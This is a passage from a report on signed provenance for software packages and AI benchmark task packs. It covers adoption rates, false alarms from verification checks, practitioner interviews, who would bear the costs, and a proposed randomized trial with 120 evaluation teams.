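Uptake looks much lower when researchers count packages instead of uploads. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby. As of May 2026, between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had an attestation or similar record for their latest release. This count includes abandoned packages, which may not have had a release since attestations became available.

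Signed provenance is more common among packages that release regularly. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) sampled npm packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. Signed provenance was available for 51.4% of the popular packages and 25.9% of the randomly chosen ones. Counting releases instead of packages would have distorted these figures, because three packages accounted for at least 59% of the npm releases in each of his first three samples. For task packs, the most useful figure would be the share of evaluation runs that used a signed pack, because signing a pack protects nobody if it is never run.

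NVIDIA's NGC catalog is still the best example of uptake for AI models, because NVIDIA signs everything it publishes there. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users who want to check a model have to install a tool, download the signature and run the check themselves. The instructions also have users download the certificate from the service that supplies the model, so an intruder in that service could replace both the model and the certificate.

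OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. A prototype signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and then displays the signature's status. OpenSSF calls this proof that hubs can offer a verified ecosystem, but it doesn't report how many models were signed or how many users checked a signature. For Hugging Face, the 2023 figure of 0.1% still appears to be the latest available.

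Publishers who sign have some good habits that signing doesn't explain. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from their public source and compared the results with the published files. On npm, packages with provenance had a success rate 24.5 percentage points higher than the others when the researchers ignored the provenance record. Using the record added only 1.5 points. A signature may indicate a careful publisher today, but it will be a less reliable sign if every registry signs by default.

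### How often anyone checks

None of these figures shows how many downloads users verified. A registry can count the attestations it stores, but not the checks that evaluators run on their own computers. No major registry appears to publish a verification rate.

Even experienced distributors can overlook the check. In *Pre-PEP discussion*, a forum thread about ending PGP signatures for Python itself, a Debian packager had just learned that Debian wasn't using the signatures to verify the source files it received, and he planned to fix this. Supporting Sigstore instead would have meant changing at least two of Debian's tools, which he found hard to justify for a single project. He thought people would probably forget to check manually. LWN, a Linux news site, lists such tooling changes among Sigstore's disadvantages, along with its dependence on a handful of login providers.

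The closest thing to a measurement of how many users check provenance comes from pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages. Since November 2025 it has had an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public code repositories that had turned it on. The count excludes private projects, and the setting only compares the kinds of evidence the registry lists, which is less strict than checking a signature against an expected identity.

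He also found that in September 2026 the setting blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and of 76 of 997 recently updated ones. One release, `semver` 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of `semver`. Quillmere could cause the same problem if it released version 2.0 through its workflow and then uploaded a corrected grader for version 1.1 by hand. Benchmarks are especially prone to this because people return to old versions to check old scores.

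False alarms matter because real attacks are rare. Suppose that one downloaded pack in 1,000 is malicious, and that a check catches them all but also stops 1.6% of good packs. In 100,000 downloads, it would raise about 1,700 alarms, 100 of them real. People soon learn to dismiss alarms like these. Of the repositories that had turned on pnpm's setting, 37.1% had made exceptions to it. Most exceptions named exact versions, which is fairly safe, but 290 repositories exempted whole packages and would also accept an attacker's next release.

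Signature checks can avoid some false alarms by ignoring version tags. A workflow's signing identity often includes the tag, so it changes with each release. Santos-Grueiro found that a rule requiring the full identity to stay the same would raise an alarm for 75.8% of software packages with at least two such signatures. Ignoring the tag or branch reduced this to 13.9%. A benchmark runner should therefore record Quillmere's repository and workflow file, and accept any version tag.

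The evidence on attacks supports the sceptics, at least for this kind of check. In 12 reconstructed thefts of publishing credentials, the pnpm rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases, and the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence of their own. Refusing any release less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41 without any signatures. Evaluators can usually wait a day for a benchmark, but waiting works only if somebody else discovers the attack first, and a pack with 30 users may go unexamined for months.

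Signatures can also be useful when nobody checks them routinely. In December 2024 attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that attestations helped investigators audit the attack. According to Santos-Grueiro, two of the malicious versions were published through the project's own workflow and two with an old upload token. An installer that required an attestation could have stopped the two published with the token.

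### Interviews with practitioners

Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, interviewed 17 security practitioners about Sigstore. Sigstore had removed much of their key-management work. The remaining obstacles were fitting it into existing systems, privacy concerns, and conditions inside their organisations. A benchmark team with secret tasks might share the privacy concerns, since Sigstore's public log can reveal a repository's name.

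*An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) interviewed 18 practitioners at 13 organisations and found that they disagreed about how important signing is. This is a warning to advocates of signing, because even security professionals don't all make it a priority.

These interviews are better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are. Kalu and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, in-toto's steering group and the organisers of a large cloud-software conference. Their participants had a median of 13 years' experience and were current or prospective Sigstore users.

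A small academic benchmark team is quite different. It may release a pack twice a year, so an afternoon spent learning to sign is a lot of time per release. It probably has no security specialist, and the student who set up the workflow will graduate. But it has few old systems to adapt and often keeps its code on GitHub already. The PyPI figures are probably a better guide to such a team than the interviews, because the figures include many small projects that got attestations without deciding to sign anything.

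Experience with software should also apply better to task packs than to AI models. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish trained models from files whose behavior people can work out by reading them. Instructions and test scripts are mostly readable in this way, so an evaluator who gets an alarm can compare two versions and see what changed.

### Signed task packs as of October 2026

No benchmark registry is known to require publisher signatures. This finding is provisional because it rests mainly on the Harbor guide from August 2026 and the Inspect Evals guide from June 2026, neither of which described a signing step. Either project may have changed its rules since, and a company could be signing packs in a private registry without outsiders knowing.

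Ordinary software registries haven't fully solved the problem either. McCann compared eight package systems and found none that required signatures from both the publisher and the registry, gave the registry its own cryptographic identity, and made the user's software enforce the result. He works for a company and proposes a scheme with all three features, so his standard favours his own design.

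### Who would pay and who would control access

| Way to raise use | Who bears the cost | Who becomes the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic signing at upload | The registry, which has to build and run the service | The registry and the login providers it accepts |
| Verification by default in evaluation software | The software's developers, and evaluators who lose time to false alarms | The developers, who decide which signers and failures count |
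| Leaderboard or conference rules | Publishers and evaluators who prepare the records, and organisers who check them | The organisers and the signing services they accept |
| Procurement or audit requirements | AI companies and evaluators, who may pass the cost on to buyers | The buyer or the auditor |

Automatic signing at upload has the best record of getting people to sign. But if the registry signs on Quillmere's behalf, as in the Kaggle prototype, a dishonest operator could alter the pack before signing it. Harbor would do better to copy PyPI and have Quillmere's own workflow sign the pack before uploading it, so that the registry can't alter it unnoticed. Publishers who upload from a laptop would need another method.

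Verification by default matters more for protection, because the check happens without anyone having to remember it. Harbor and Inspect each serve many evaluators, so a few developers could add verification once for all of them. Those developers would also gain some power over which benchmarks people run. An evaluator should be able to override a failed check, provided the override appears in the published result.

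Leaderboards could start by requiring a digest for every submitted score and showing whether the pack was signed. This would be easier than a strict signature rule, which would exclude older benchmarks whose authors have moved on. The proposal for conferences to require signed records of experiments has the same difficulty, and organisers would also need to check the records they collect.

Procurement rules suit tests with serious consequences, such as those a government uses to approve an AI system, because the buyer can insist on verification and pay for it. In ordinary research, the same rules would mostly favour large laboratories with compliance staff. They could also encourage the false confidence that sceptics fear, since an auditor can easily confirm that a signature exists without checking whether the graders work.

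### A trial with 120 evaluation teams

A randomized trial could test both sides' predictions. Suppose 120 teams agree to run ten signed task packs each over six months. They know that the researchers may alter some packs harmlessly, but not which ones. The researchers divide them at random into three groups of 40:

1. Teams in the first group get written instructions for verifying a pack.
2. In the second group, the benchmark software verifies every pack and shows a warning if the check fails.
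3. In the third group, the software refuses to run a pack that fails unless the team overrides it and gives a reason.

Each team receives ten packs, one of which has been altered by adding a comment to a grader. The other nine are genuine, but some come from publishers who have recently renamed a workflow or fixed an old version by hand, because these changes are likely to cause false alarms.

The first outcome is the verification rate, the share of runs in which a check finished before the first task began. It should be close to 100% in the second and third groups, so the researchers would also record how many teams noticed the altered pack and stopped. With 40 teams per group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50% in the share of teams that did so.

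The second outcome is the share of genuine packs that raised an alarm. Each group would run 360 genuine packs. If none raised an alarm, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.8%, provided the runs were independent. The third outcome is how many minutes evaluators spend per run, including time spent investigating alarms.

Publishers need a separate test. A registry could turn on automatic signing for a random half of its new publishers and give the other half instructions for signing. It would compare the two groups on the share of releases with valid signatures and the minutes each publisher spent on signing.

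The advocates would have a strong case if automatic checks led most teams to stop the altered pack, kept false alarms below 1%, and added only a few minutes to each run. If teams overrode real alarms about as often as false ones, the sceptics would be right about checking, no matter how many publishers had signed.
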